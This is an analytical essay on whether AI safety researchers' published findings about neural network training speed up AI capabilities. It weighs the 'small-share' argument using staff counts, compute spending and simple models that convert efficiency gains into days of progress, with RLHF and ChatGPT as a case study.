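# Do Safety Researchers' Findings About Neural Network Training Speed Up AI? The Argument That Their Contribution Is Negligible Next to Industry's

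## What is the argument, and what would make it true?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the program makes few errors on a set of examples. Training science is research on how neural networks learn: what changes inside them during training, why they generalise (cope with cases not in the examples), and how their performance grows with scale (more data, weights and computing power).

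Some of the people who study neural network training work on AI safety. They fear that advanced AI could do great harm if nobody understands what it learns in training, and they publish much of what they find. Companies that want stronger AI can read the same papers, so safety researchers may unintentionally add to capabilities, which are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. This unintended gain is called a capabilities externality. Many people in the field see it as a drawback, because stronger systems that arrive sooner leave less time to make them safe.

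A common answer, the small-share argument, is that safety researchers' findings speed up AI by a negligible amount. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have far more people, money and computing power than safety groups do, so whatever safety groups contribute adds little to the total. The argument rests on several assumptions, and some could be true while others are false.

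### Why safety researchers study training

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reason. It uses "alignment" to mean the problem of making sure that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Developers mostly pursue this indirectly, by training the model on example answers they choose or on people's ratings of answers. Training turns these data into internal machinery that nobody designed, and many different settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well. Two networks with identical scores may reach their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Good test results are therefore weak evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and the paper concludes that alignment needs an understanding of how data shape a network's insides.

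They also describe a way in which training could settle on the wrong solution even when the data point to the right one. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of generalisation that Sumio Watanabe developed. Take two solutions. The intended one fits the data slightly better but is complex; a shortcut fits slightly worse but is simple. A Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over solutions according to how well they explain the n examples so far, pays for poor fit in proportion to n and for complexity in proportion to log n. It therefore prefers the shortcut for as long as

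n / log n < (extra complexity of the intended solution) / (extra error of the shortcut)

and changes over once n outgrows that bound. If the shortcut is a crude imitation of good behaviour, a model could spend a long stretch of its training there, and perhaps remain. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, as the authors acknowledge. They point to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in which training approached a simpler solution first and moved to a more complex one later. There, though, the simple solution was the one that generalised and the complex one had memorised its examples, so the experiment supports the order of events and leaves the danger as a conjecture.

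A related worry is that a model can lose an ability it gained earlier in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes aligning the learning process itself, and cites the finding that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, can appear during training and later fade. The review infers that safety training that relied on this ability would likely become brittle as the ability faded. Even without that inference, the finding gives safety researchers a reason to watch training as it happens.

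Knowledge of how training works is useful to safety researchers, but also to people with other aims. Each step of training moves a model's weights in whatever direction reduces the error. If the steps are too large, they overshoot, the error jumps, and weeks of computing may be wasted. Suppose a safety researcher finds which internal change comes just before the jump. An overseer could use that finding to tell when a model is reorganising itself, and so when to check whether earlier safety training has survived. An engineer at a frontier lab could use it to take the largest steps that are still stable, finish sooner and lose fewer runs. This is algorithmic progress, a better method that gives the same performance for less compute (computing power), even if the researcher did not intend it.

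People in mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have the same concern. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists capability gains and dual use among the risks of the work. In the forum discussion *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one participant described a pattern in which safety work helps people understand their networks better, perhaps including how the training signal flows through a deep one, and somebody then uses that understanding on a larger and more complicated network.

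### Christiano's statement and the premises behind it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI at the start of the year, answered questions in an online thread at the end of April 2021. One person asked him to imagine that a century had passed and his research had clearly turned out bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. He replied that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, the bigger risk is usually that the work does not matter at all. He thought people who dwell on side effects often make a large quantitative error, because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort. He also listed ways his research might do harm, in rough order of plausibility, and the last was that alignment techniques might significantly hasten dangerous AI.

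When a participant pressed him on the special dangers of AI, Christiano, in *AMA*, gave the statement that people still cite. Even if he worked full time on pushing the field forward, he would be "a small part of that effort", whereas he accounted for a much larger share of the things that people would regret missing if AI advanced more quickly. And he was not trying to push the field forward. The things he had in mind are those that need to happen before powerful AI arrives, alignment research above all. (Another participant doubted the "small part", on the ground that people who are right about AI safety may see things about AI that most researchers miss.)

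Two years later, Christiano (2023) gave the reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, where he defended his own part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He expected the incidental capabilities progress from safety research to be a small part of the total because safety researchers are few, they are not focused on speeding things up, and the field has diminishing returns to parallel research, since the efforts of people working at the same time overlap. He also called RLHF increasingly "overdetermined", meaning that somebody would have done it regardless. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn the general expectation.

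Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Safety groups make up a small share of the total research effort behind AI progress.
2. A group's share of the effort roughly tracks its share of the progress.
3. Safety groups do not aim their work at capabilities, so each of their researchers adds less to capabilities than a researcher at a frontier lab does.
4. Others would soon have found the same things anyway.

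The conclusion is that AI becomes capable only very slightly sooner when safety groups publish their training science. The relevant measure is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of work.

The contribution could be negligible for either of two reasons. If progress is roughly proportional to effort, a small group with other aims contributes little, whether or not anyone would have repeated its work. If rivals were a few weeks from the same discovery, the group sped up progress by only a few weeks, however important the discovery was. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to point to very important findings that nobody else was about to make.

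The premise about aims is also disputed. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one participant extended it from interpretability to statistical learning theory, which is close to the theoretical end of training science. The participant reasoned that getting more out of the standard training method is hard and many people are trying, so someone who isn't trying probably won't do it by accident. Another replied that the physicists who first worked on nuclear fission weren't working on weapons either.

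The main objection to the small-share argument is that a group's share of research effort is a poor guide to its effect on progress. On this view, AI research is limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas, and ideas are easy to copy, so one published insight can reach every frontier lab at once.

### Tiny, temporary, or outweighed

People who use the argument often conflate three claims: that the acceleration is tiny, that it is temporary, and that it is smaller than the gain to safety. Each can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

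Whether the acceleration is tiny depends on how many days or weeks sooner powerful AI arrives. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that it put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. The guess covers training language models as well as safety research proper.

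Better evidence would combine headcounts and budgets with an estimate of how much faster research goes when more people or ideas are added. That depends heavily on experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from final training runs or serving users. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case labour for compute. If it is low and compute is the bottleneck, a free idea from outside has to wait for machines and speeds up research very little. If labs have spare machines but lack good ideas to test, the same idea helps a lot. Another approach is to trace a single finding into later models and measure how much compute it saved.

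The claim that others would soon make the same discoveries needs different evidence. Cases where several teams made a discovery independently would support it, and so would short gaps between a publication and a rival reaching the same result on its own. Such gaps are hard to observe, because a lab that already had a finding may never have published it. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture answered Christiano on this point. It argued that few machine learning researchers work at the cutting edge, that those few were under little market pressure before ChatGPT, and that what looks obvious to one person is often not obvious to others. It added that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would add up.

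Conjecture also argued that a small step taken early can have large consequences later, because progress on a new line of research looks exponential until the line is used up. A speedup described as "temporary" may therefore still have lasting effects. Suppose a finding comes out six months before rivals would have made it. If labs use the six months to build on it, later milestones may come earlier too, and some of the gain lasts. If they spend the six months short of chips, the gain may vanish by the time the rivals would have caught up. So even if somebody else would have made the discovery, the effect depends on how long they would have taken and what the labs did in the meantime. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two people argued over how much investment to credit to ChatGPT, and one sensibly proposed measuring the effect by how many dollars of investment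 moved and how far forward in time.

The third claim is about differential progress, which means advancing safety faster relative to capabilities, whatever the absolute speed of each. If a paper brought a new capability forward by a month but saved safety researchers three years, most people in the field would want it published, even though the acceleration would not be tiny and might not be temporary. A paper that sped the labs up by a single day, and that no safety researcher ever used, would do more harm than good despite its tiny acceleration.

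One participant in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* reasoned that publishing must be very good for relative progress, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, and the same help goes much further in a small field. Another replied that it is "all one tech tree". This person thought that understanding a network improves the ability to align it and the ability to make it stronger in rough proportion, and that when a finding does favour one side, nobody can tell which until years later. If that is right, the ratio of safety benefit to capabilities benefit depends on what the findings are like and can't be worked out by counting researchers. Estimating it would require sampling findings and checking who used them, and for what. Even then, someone would have to decide how many months of capabilities progress a month of safety progress is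 worth, which is a judgement about risk.

Christiano's 2021 statement is mostly a claim of this third kind, since it compares his share of the speedup in AI with his share of the alignment work that would be lost without him. People who repeat it often leave out its condition. He was comfortable with the balance unless alignment work wasn't really helping much, in which case he wrote that he would have more important reasons not to do it.

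## How much larger is the labs' effort than that of safety groups?

The first premise of the small-share argument is that safety groups do a small part of the research behind AI progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are undoubtedly bigger than the non-profits, but how much bigger depends heavily on whether one counts people, money or compute, and on which people one counts.

### People

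*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post, lists the 67 known active technical safety organisations and estimates that they have 604 full-time equivalent staff (two half-time people make one). Another 500 or so people work on policy, governance and advocacy, and are left out here. In 2022 the same author counted about 300 technical staff.

The author estimated each figure from the organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work. The post describes these estimates as intuitive guesses, so 604 is a rough figure. One reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The largest categories are language model safety, interpretability and a mixed group that includes jailbreaks and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on work that is hard for people to check). Only some of the people in these categories study training.

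Figures for the labs are cruder, and they include salespeople, lawyers and office staff as well as researchers. A commenter on the post quoted an estimate that OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by 2025. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in mid-2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a short news item that appeared before the company published its accounts.

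The labs also seem to be growing faster. The post's author fitted a growth rate of 21 percent a year to technical safety staff, while the commenter guessed 30 to 40 percent for capabilities research. If safety staff kept growing at 21 percent and capabilities research at 35 percent, the ratio of capabilities research to safety staff would double in a little over six years.

### Money and compute

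Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times tally made after first-quarter earnings. Philanthropists gave AI safety about $110–130 million in 2024, according to *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that summarises other people's estimates. The first figure is about 6,000 times the second, but that ratio greatly overstates the gap in research effort.

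One reason is that these companies buy most of their machines for other purposes. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

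Frontier labs also use part of their compute to answer users' questions. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and development (R&D) and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, however, shows a much smaller share of compute going to customers. According to the calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion served paying customers and at most $640 million went to free access. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, its AI model. This figure is an imprecise measure of research spending, because internal use includes tasks such as drafting contracts.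 Still, the claim that labs spend most of their compute on users is wrong for Anthropic and was only about half right for OpenAI.

Capital spending also can't simply be added to the labs' spending, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines from cloud companies. The chips that Microsoft buys and the rent that OpenAI pays for them are largely the same resource, so adding them would count much of it twice. Long contracts further inflate the headline figures. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025, but under agreements lasting one to twenty years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

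R&D compute is a better measure. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, according to Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Only about 10 percent of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion or so covered trial runs to find out whether a method works, basic research, synthetic data (training examples that a model writes) and models that OpenAI never released. Experiment compute is therefore a large part of the $4.5 billion, but not all of it.

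Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public. Final runs took about 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. They warn that experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The totals have since grown quickly. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and if R&D again gets half, that would be $25 billion. Anthropic's total compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

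Safety groups have far less money than the labs. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder described in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities and individual researchers. Anthropic spent 29 times as much, $5.93 billion, in six months. Even MiniMax, which spends far less than the leading labs, used $141 million of R&D compute in a year, more than philanthropists gave the whole safety field in 2024, including money for salaries.

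The $120 million comes to about $110,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 technical and non-technical people in the field. Companies and governments pay some of these people, which leaves more for the rest, but there can't be much left for chips after salaries. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute comes to about $1.7 million for each of its 3,000 employees, not counting salaries. These averages can mislead, since a safety team inside a lab may get far more compute than any non-profit.

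### Three denominators

Someone who says that safety groups are a small share of the effort may be comparing them with all machine learning researchers, all technical staff at the frontier labs, or only the people who work on how large models are trained. These three populations differ enormously in size.

Suppose that 100,000 people worldwide do machine learning research. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 8,000 employees between them. If half are technical and Google DeepMind has another 2,000 technical staff, the three labs have 6,000 in total. Suppose also that 200 people at each lab, or 600 in all, work on how large models are trained. All of these numbers except the 8,000 are round guesses or are calculated from them.

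The safety count should also include only researchers who study training. Most of the 600 technical safety researchers work on other things, so comparing all of them with the 600 people who train large models would wrongly suggest that safety groups do half the world's training science. If one in ten of the safety researchers studies training, the right number is 60.

| Compared with | Assumed size | For each of 600 technical safety researchers | For each of 60 who study training |
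|---|---|---|---|
| All machine learning researchers | 100,000 | about 170 | about 1,700 |
| All technical staff at three frontier labs | 6,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Lab staff who work on how large models are trained | 600 | 1 | 10 |

The bottom right cell is the relevant one for a claim about training science, and it supports the small-share argument much less than the top row does. Most machine learning researchers could never have made the discoveries at issue. Someone who builds a system to read X-rays or designs a chatbot's app adds to the total without adding to what anybody knows about how networks learn. If 60 safety researchers and 600 lab researchers work on the same subject, the safety researchers are about 9 percent of the people, which is a minority but hardly a negligible one.

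This ratio is also the least certain. It would be 50 to one if 1,500 people work on training at the labs and 30 on the safety side, but 2.5 to one if the numbers are 300 and 120. Universities belong in this comparison because academics study optimisation and generalisation and the labs can read their papers. Adding 1,000 academics to the 600 people at the labs would raise the ratio from 10 to one to about 27 to one.

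Safety groups have a much smaller share of the compute than of the researchers. If each of the 60 safety researchers had $100,000 of compute a year, which is generous given the figures above, together they would have $6 million. OpenAI alone had about $4.5 billion of R&D compute outside its final training runs in 2024, or 750 times as much. So these 60 people could make up 9 percent of the researchers but have around a tenth of a percent of the compute. Which figure better predicts their share of the progress depends on whether ideas or compute limit progress. Safety groups are smaller on both measures, but only their share of compute is small enough to show by itself that their contribution is negligible.

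### Who counts as a safety researcher?

All these ratios depend on being able to tell safety researchers from other researchers. The growth analysis counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, whoever employs them. It listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one commenter thought the real figure was over 40. Another was surprised that it listed so few at Anthropic and DeepMind. The author conceded that many lab employees might work on safety some of the time, and that the method would miss them.

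A third commenter suspected a larger undercount. The author's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, as if the author kept discovering people who had been in the field all along. Taken literally, that pattern implied that the 2025 count was too low by 50 to 100 percent. The author's reply weakens this inference somewhat. The new version included more organisations, which fits the commenter's theory, but it also assumed that every organisation had always had as many staff as it has now. That assumption raises the estimates for past years but isn't evidence that the 2025 count is too low.

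But suppose the true number is 1,200 and the missing 600 all work inside the three labs. Moving them from the labs' side to the safety side lowers the ratio in the middle row from 10 to 4.5. Another wiki page, *Safety Research & Resources*, reports a broader estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including those at labs and universities. That figure may include people who aren't technical researchers, but if even 3,000 were, and 1,000 of them worked at the three labs, there would be fewer than two lab staff for each safety researcher.

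In the bottom row, relabeling one large team could shift the result. If 60 of the 600 lab researchers who work on training described their work as safety research, the comparison would be 540 to 120, and the ratio would again drop from 10 to 4.5.

Whether lab teams belong on the safety side depends on whose work the argument is meant to defend. If it is meant to defend independent groups that publish, lab teams belong with industry, because they use the lab's machines and follow its rules about what they can release. Those rules have tightened since about 2022, according to Transformer, and a former OpenAI employee described a large staff of policy, legal and communications people who vetted papers. If the argument is meant to defend anyone who does research for the sake of safety, lab teams count as safety researchers. Christiano did his early work on RLHF at OpenAI, so a count of independent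 groups would leave out the work he was defending. People who exclude lab teams from the safety side can't use the resulting comparison to defend those teams' work.

Universities complicate the headcount in a different way, because a researcher there can join the safety field without changing subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 about why language researchers were taking up mechanistic interpretability. Their reasons included students who needed advisors and funders who needed people to fund. If a professor who has studied the inner workings of networks for ten years takes a safety grant, the safety headcount goes up by one, but the research stays the same, so the change adds no capabilities research.

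Researchers also move between labs and safety groups. Jacob Hilton worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit that Christiano founded. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a founder and several researchers who came from frontier labs. Others have moved from safety work to labs, and some have even founded labs. A headcount on a given day puts each of these people on one side only. Counting years of work would be fairer, so that someone with five years at a lab and two at a non-profit would add five to one side and two to the other. But this would still miss the knowledge people take with them. A researcher who spends two years on training science at a non-profit and then joins a lab's training team brings whatever the non-profit learned, including what it chose not to publish.

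## How does a small contribution translate into time gained?

Adding 10 percent more people to a problem rarely produces 10 percent more progress, because they partly repeat one another's work and share the same machines. In an early 2023 forum argument about capabilities externalities, one participant estimated that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. The participant was almost certainly Christiano, since a reply mentions his early work on human feedback. He reasoned that even 10 percent more people working directly on capabilities would probably add only about 3 percent, and that safety researchers would add less because speed isn't their aim. He called this a rough a priori argument and said people should look at the facts in any given case.

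### From a share of the people to a share of the speed

The estimate combines several guesses, and it helps to pull them apart. Let s be the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher. Let b be how much the average safety researcher adds to capabilities, compared with somebody who works on them directly, and let u be the part of that contribution that nobody else would have made in time. Then s × b × u is the effective addition to the field's effort. An exponent λ (lambda) stands for the diminishing returns to parallel research:

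speedup = (1 + s × b × u)^λ − 1

If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the speed. Christiano's figure of 3 percent more speed for 10 percent more people implies a λ of about 0.3. He seems to have had about 10 percent in mind for b. A comment a few weeks later, apparently also his, used a simpler model that multiplied this 10 percent by the safety researchers' share of the field (1 to 10 percent). The comment then compared the result with the good that the same research does.

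With s and b both at 10 percent and u at 1, the speedup is 0.3 percent. A field that moves 0.3 percent faster for a year ends the year about one day ahead. The table starts from that case and changes the assumptions.

| What changes | Speedup | Days gained per year of research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 1 |
| Safety researchers are scarcer (s = 1%) | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| Safety researchers are more common (s = 40%) | 1.2% | 4 |
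| Others would have done half of it anyway (u = 0.5) | 0.15% | 0.5 |
| Efforts overlap less (λ = 0.6) | 0.6% | 2 |
| A safety researcher adds as much as a capabilities researcher (b = 100%) | 2.9% | 11 |
| A safety researcher adds ten times as much (b = 1,000%) | 23% | 84 |
| s = 40%, b = 100% and λ = 0.6 together | 22% | 82 |

The value of b matters far more here than headcounts. The ratio of lab researchers to safety researchers who study training ran from 2.5 to 50 to one, and that range only moves the answer between about five hours and about four days a year. The second commenter called b the most interesting disagreement and believed that many people in the safety community would put it at about 100 percent, or at ten times that for good alignment work. At 100 percent, he would think capabilities externalities worth some thought when choosing a project, and at ten times that, he would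 think them a major consideration.

Ten percent is probably too low for training science because it is an average over all safety research, including work such as testing chatbots for dangerous answers, which adds almost nothing to what a lab knows about training. Somebody who works out why large steps make training unstable is studying the same problem as the lab's own engineers. If b is 50 percent for that person, the gain is about five days a year instead of one. But u is likely to be low for findings with a high b, because the lab's engineers and many academics are working on the same problems.

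The 0.3 for λ is also a guess, and it combines two different obstacles, researchers duplicating each other's work and researchers waiting for compute. Multiplying by a small u may therefore count some of the duplication twice, since a finding that others would have made anyway is one kind of duplication. The second commenter reduced the estimate further, on the view that capabilities research accounted for less than 30 percent of what brings powerful AI closer, and that the rest came from cheaper compute, experience with products, growth in the number of skilled people and so on. That would reduce the one day to about eight hours, though it probably counts the importance of compute twice.

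Better evidence on λ is scarce. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report, listed in the institute's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued that even if automated research supplied millions of virtual researchers, the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work might cap progress. This is a reason to expect strong diminishing returns in a huge field, but it doesn't give a value of λ for a field of a few thousand people.

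### What one finding is worth in days

Some research findings are also worth far more than others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that one safety researcher in a hundred produced a finding each year worth ten years of a capabilities researcher's work, and the other ninety-nine contributed nothing. Then b would still be 10 percent. Critics of the small-share argument worry about that one finding, so it is useful to work out how much time a single finding could gain.

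Suppose algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by G each year. After t years, a lab needs only 1/G^t as much compute for the same performance. Now somebody publishes a finding that multiplies efficiency by g. The field would have needed t years to get there by itself, where G^t = g. Solving for t and counting in days gives

days gained = 365 × ln(g) / ln(G)

A finding that cuts training compute by 10 percent has a g of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. It gains about 35 days if algorithmic progress is 3x a year, and about 21 days if it is 6x a year. The gain is smaller when the field moves quickly because others would have made the same progress sooner.

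| Algorithmic progress per year | 1% less compute | 10% less compute | 50% less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 days | 35 days | 230 days |
| 4x | 3 days | 28 days | 183 days |
| 6x | 2 days | 21 days | 141 days |
| 20x | 1 day | 13 days | 84 days |

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x a year in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3x in *The Price of Progress*.

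These figures agree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure is about training compute. Gundlach and colleagues started from what customers pay to use a model, kept only open models so that competition between sellers wouldn't distort the prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware. A method that makes a trained model cheaper to run would affect their figure even if it didn't improve training. Amodei's figure is a guess by someone who can see one lab's unpublished methods.

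In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated larger gains in algorithmic efficiency than earlier work had, though their results were broadly consistent with it. So 6x a year is a sensible faster case to try alongside 3x. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They acknowledge that treating capability as a single number is a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images.

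*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports much higher figures for what it calls catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once an earlier model has reached it. Its data give a median of 16x a year across capability levels and a weighted average of about 60x. For the coming year the post expects 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. At 2x, a 10 percent saving equals 55 days of progress, and at 200x it equals about a week. Catch-up rates are probably the wrong ones here, since the small-share argument is about when the most capable systems arrive. They would suit someone worried mainly about how soon small companies could copy last year's best model.

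Two more adjustments lower the number of days. Labs also get stronger models by using more compute. If the compute in the largest training runs grew 4x a year and algorithms improved 3x, effective compute would grow 12x a year, and the 10 percent saving would bring the next level of capability forward by about 15 days instead of 35. The formula also holds only if every leading lab adopts the finding at once, the finding works on the largest models, and it adds to tricks the labs already use. If the leading lab already had the same trick and had kept it private, the publication would help its rivals catch up but wouldn't bring the most capable model forward.

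### If somebody else finds it six months later

Suppose again that a finding saves 10 percent of training compute, and that a rival would otherwise have published it six months later. During those six months, labs that use the finding are up to 35 days ahead of where they would have been without it. The rival's paper would then have closed the gap, so a milestone two years away arrives on nearly the same date either way.

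The labs used what they saved on cheaper training runs. If the savings let them try about 11 percent more experiments, and this made research 3 percent faster, they would have done an extra five days' work in six months. They would keep that gain afterward, if extra experiments help that much. A lab that started no large training run in those six months, and had enough compute for its small ones, would gain almost nothing.

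The gap between leading models gives some indirect evidence of how long rivals usually take to reach the same ideas. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. At the end of 2025, the top ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Labs that close would probably reach many of the same ideas within months of each other. However, they may be so close partly because they all read the same papers, and equal scores can also come from different methods.

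### Do small early gains compound?

The calculations above assume that a 35-day gain today brings powerful AI forward by at most 35 days. In February 2023, the company Conjecture argued that the effect could be much larger. It illustrated this with a hypothetical graph in which two exponential curves climb towards a red line, which marks the first AI system that could kill everyone. One curve gets a small boost near the beginning and reaches the line long before the other.

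The main reply in the comments seems to have come from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, since Conjecture's answer mentions him by name. He pointed out that the "small" boost in the graph cut the time left until catastrophe by a third to a half. To have that effect, a researcher would need something like a way to get GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's compute. Another commenter noticed that the boosted curve was about twice as high as the other one when it hit the line. If both curves double at the same pace, the boost doubled AI capabilities at once.

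The underlying mathematics is short. If capability C grows exponentially, then dC/dt = kC, where k is the growth rate. Suppose a finding multiplies C by g. The boosted curve is then the old curve shifted to the left by

ln(g) / k

and this shift is the same at every later date. In absolute terms, the gap between the curves does keep growing, which is why the graph looks alarming. But the gap in time stays fixed. Shah's (apparent) advice was therefore to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same amount of progress now, since that is how much sooner everything else happens. The conversion formula does the same thing.

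Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that compounding exists, and gave an example in dollars. A discovery that brings in $2 billion of extra investment, growing at 20 percent a year, is worth far more than $2 billion ten years later. It would be worth about $12.4 billion. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and also grows at 20 percent, it reaches about $1,240 billion after ten years, and the extra money is still 1 percent of it. That 1 percent is worth about 20 days of growth in both the first year and the tenth. Shah asked why one would measure the discovery in dollars when the graph was about capabilities.

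One participant in the thread suggested that the objection might hold if growth is faster than exponential. In the usual version, called hyperbolic growth, dC/dt = kC^(1+a) with a above zero, so the growth rate rises as AI gets better, for example because AI systems take over more of the research. A one-time gain still brings every later milestone forward by exactly the time the field would have needed to make that gain itself, but the same percentage gain saves more time if it comes early, when the field is slower. A 10% cut in compute saves about three months when progress is 1.5x a year, five weeks when it is 3x, and two weeks when it is 12x. So Conjecture is right on this model that early findings matter more than late ones, but it is still wrong that a gain of a few days can turn into a gain of years. Whether growth will be hyperbolic is unsettled. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote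 in a November 2025 piece on Epoch AI's list that the debate about self-accelerating software progress rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

The objection holds in full if a finding permanently raises the growth rate k, because the time gained is then proportional to the time remaining. A permanent 1 percent increase in the growth rate saves about 36 days if powerful AI is ten years off, and about a week if it is two years off. A one-time 1 percent gain in efficiency saves about three days at a growth rate of 3x a year. Some findings could plausibly raise the growth rate. A cheaper way to test ideas would help with every later idea, and a product that impresses investors could fund more research for years. Even then, the boost lasts only until somebody else would have found the same method or released the same product.

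Under other models, the gain shrinks. A participant in the same thread, apparently Christiano, thought it plausible that making AI look a year better today would bring powerful AI only half a year closer. Investment, better chips and the training of new researchers all take time, and better models don't speed them up by a full year. And if labs exhaust a line of research a month sooner but the next one begins when it would have begun anyway, the month's gain is lost.

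A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reported in the thread that the group had compared past advances in AI and other technologies, and that large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. That fits the exponential model, in which a gain neither grows nor fades. The researcher described the work as very preliminary, with a small and probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics, so it is weak evidence.

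The thread's best concrete example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a model write out its reasoning step by step before answering. According to Conjecture, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, knew the trick years before it became public, and this delay slowed progress drastically. Once labs knew the trick, they trained models to do it, which made the models more useful and attracted more investment. The commenter, apparently Christiano, replied that the method caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that people at the labs had discussed it many times. He put the effect of the delay at almost zero and asked what large gain training on chains of thought had ever produced.

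Reasoning models, which labs train to produce long chains of thought, later turned out to be as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some tests, according to the summary of an August 2025 piece on Epoch AI's list. So he underrated the idea. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in late 2024, about two and a half years after the method became widely known, which suggests that labs weren't held back by not knowing about it. Publishing the method earlier would have helped only if someone had been ready to do the rest of the work.

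### RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF is the most debated case because safety researchers developed and published it, and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, the most successful AI product yet. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. Geoffrey Irving's team there finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led the work to add it to them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

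Two months later, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave Christiano's reasons for calling RLHF overdetermined. He argued that it wasn't yet important to anyone's revenue, because imitation learning (training a model on examples of good answers) worked nearly as well. In the comments he pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. He added that if RLHF never caught on, the most likely reason would be that some cruder method worked just as well.

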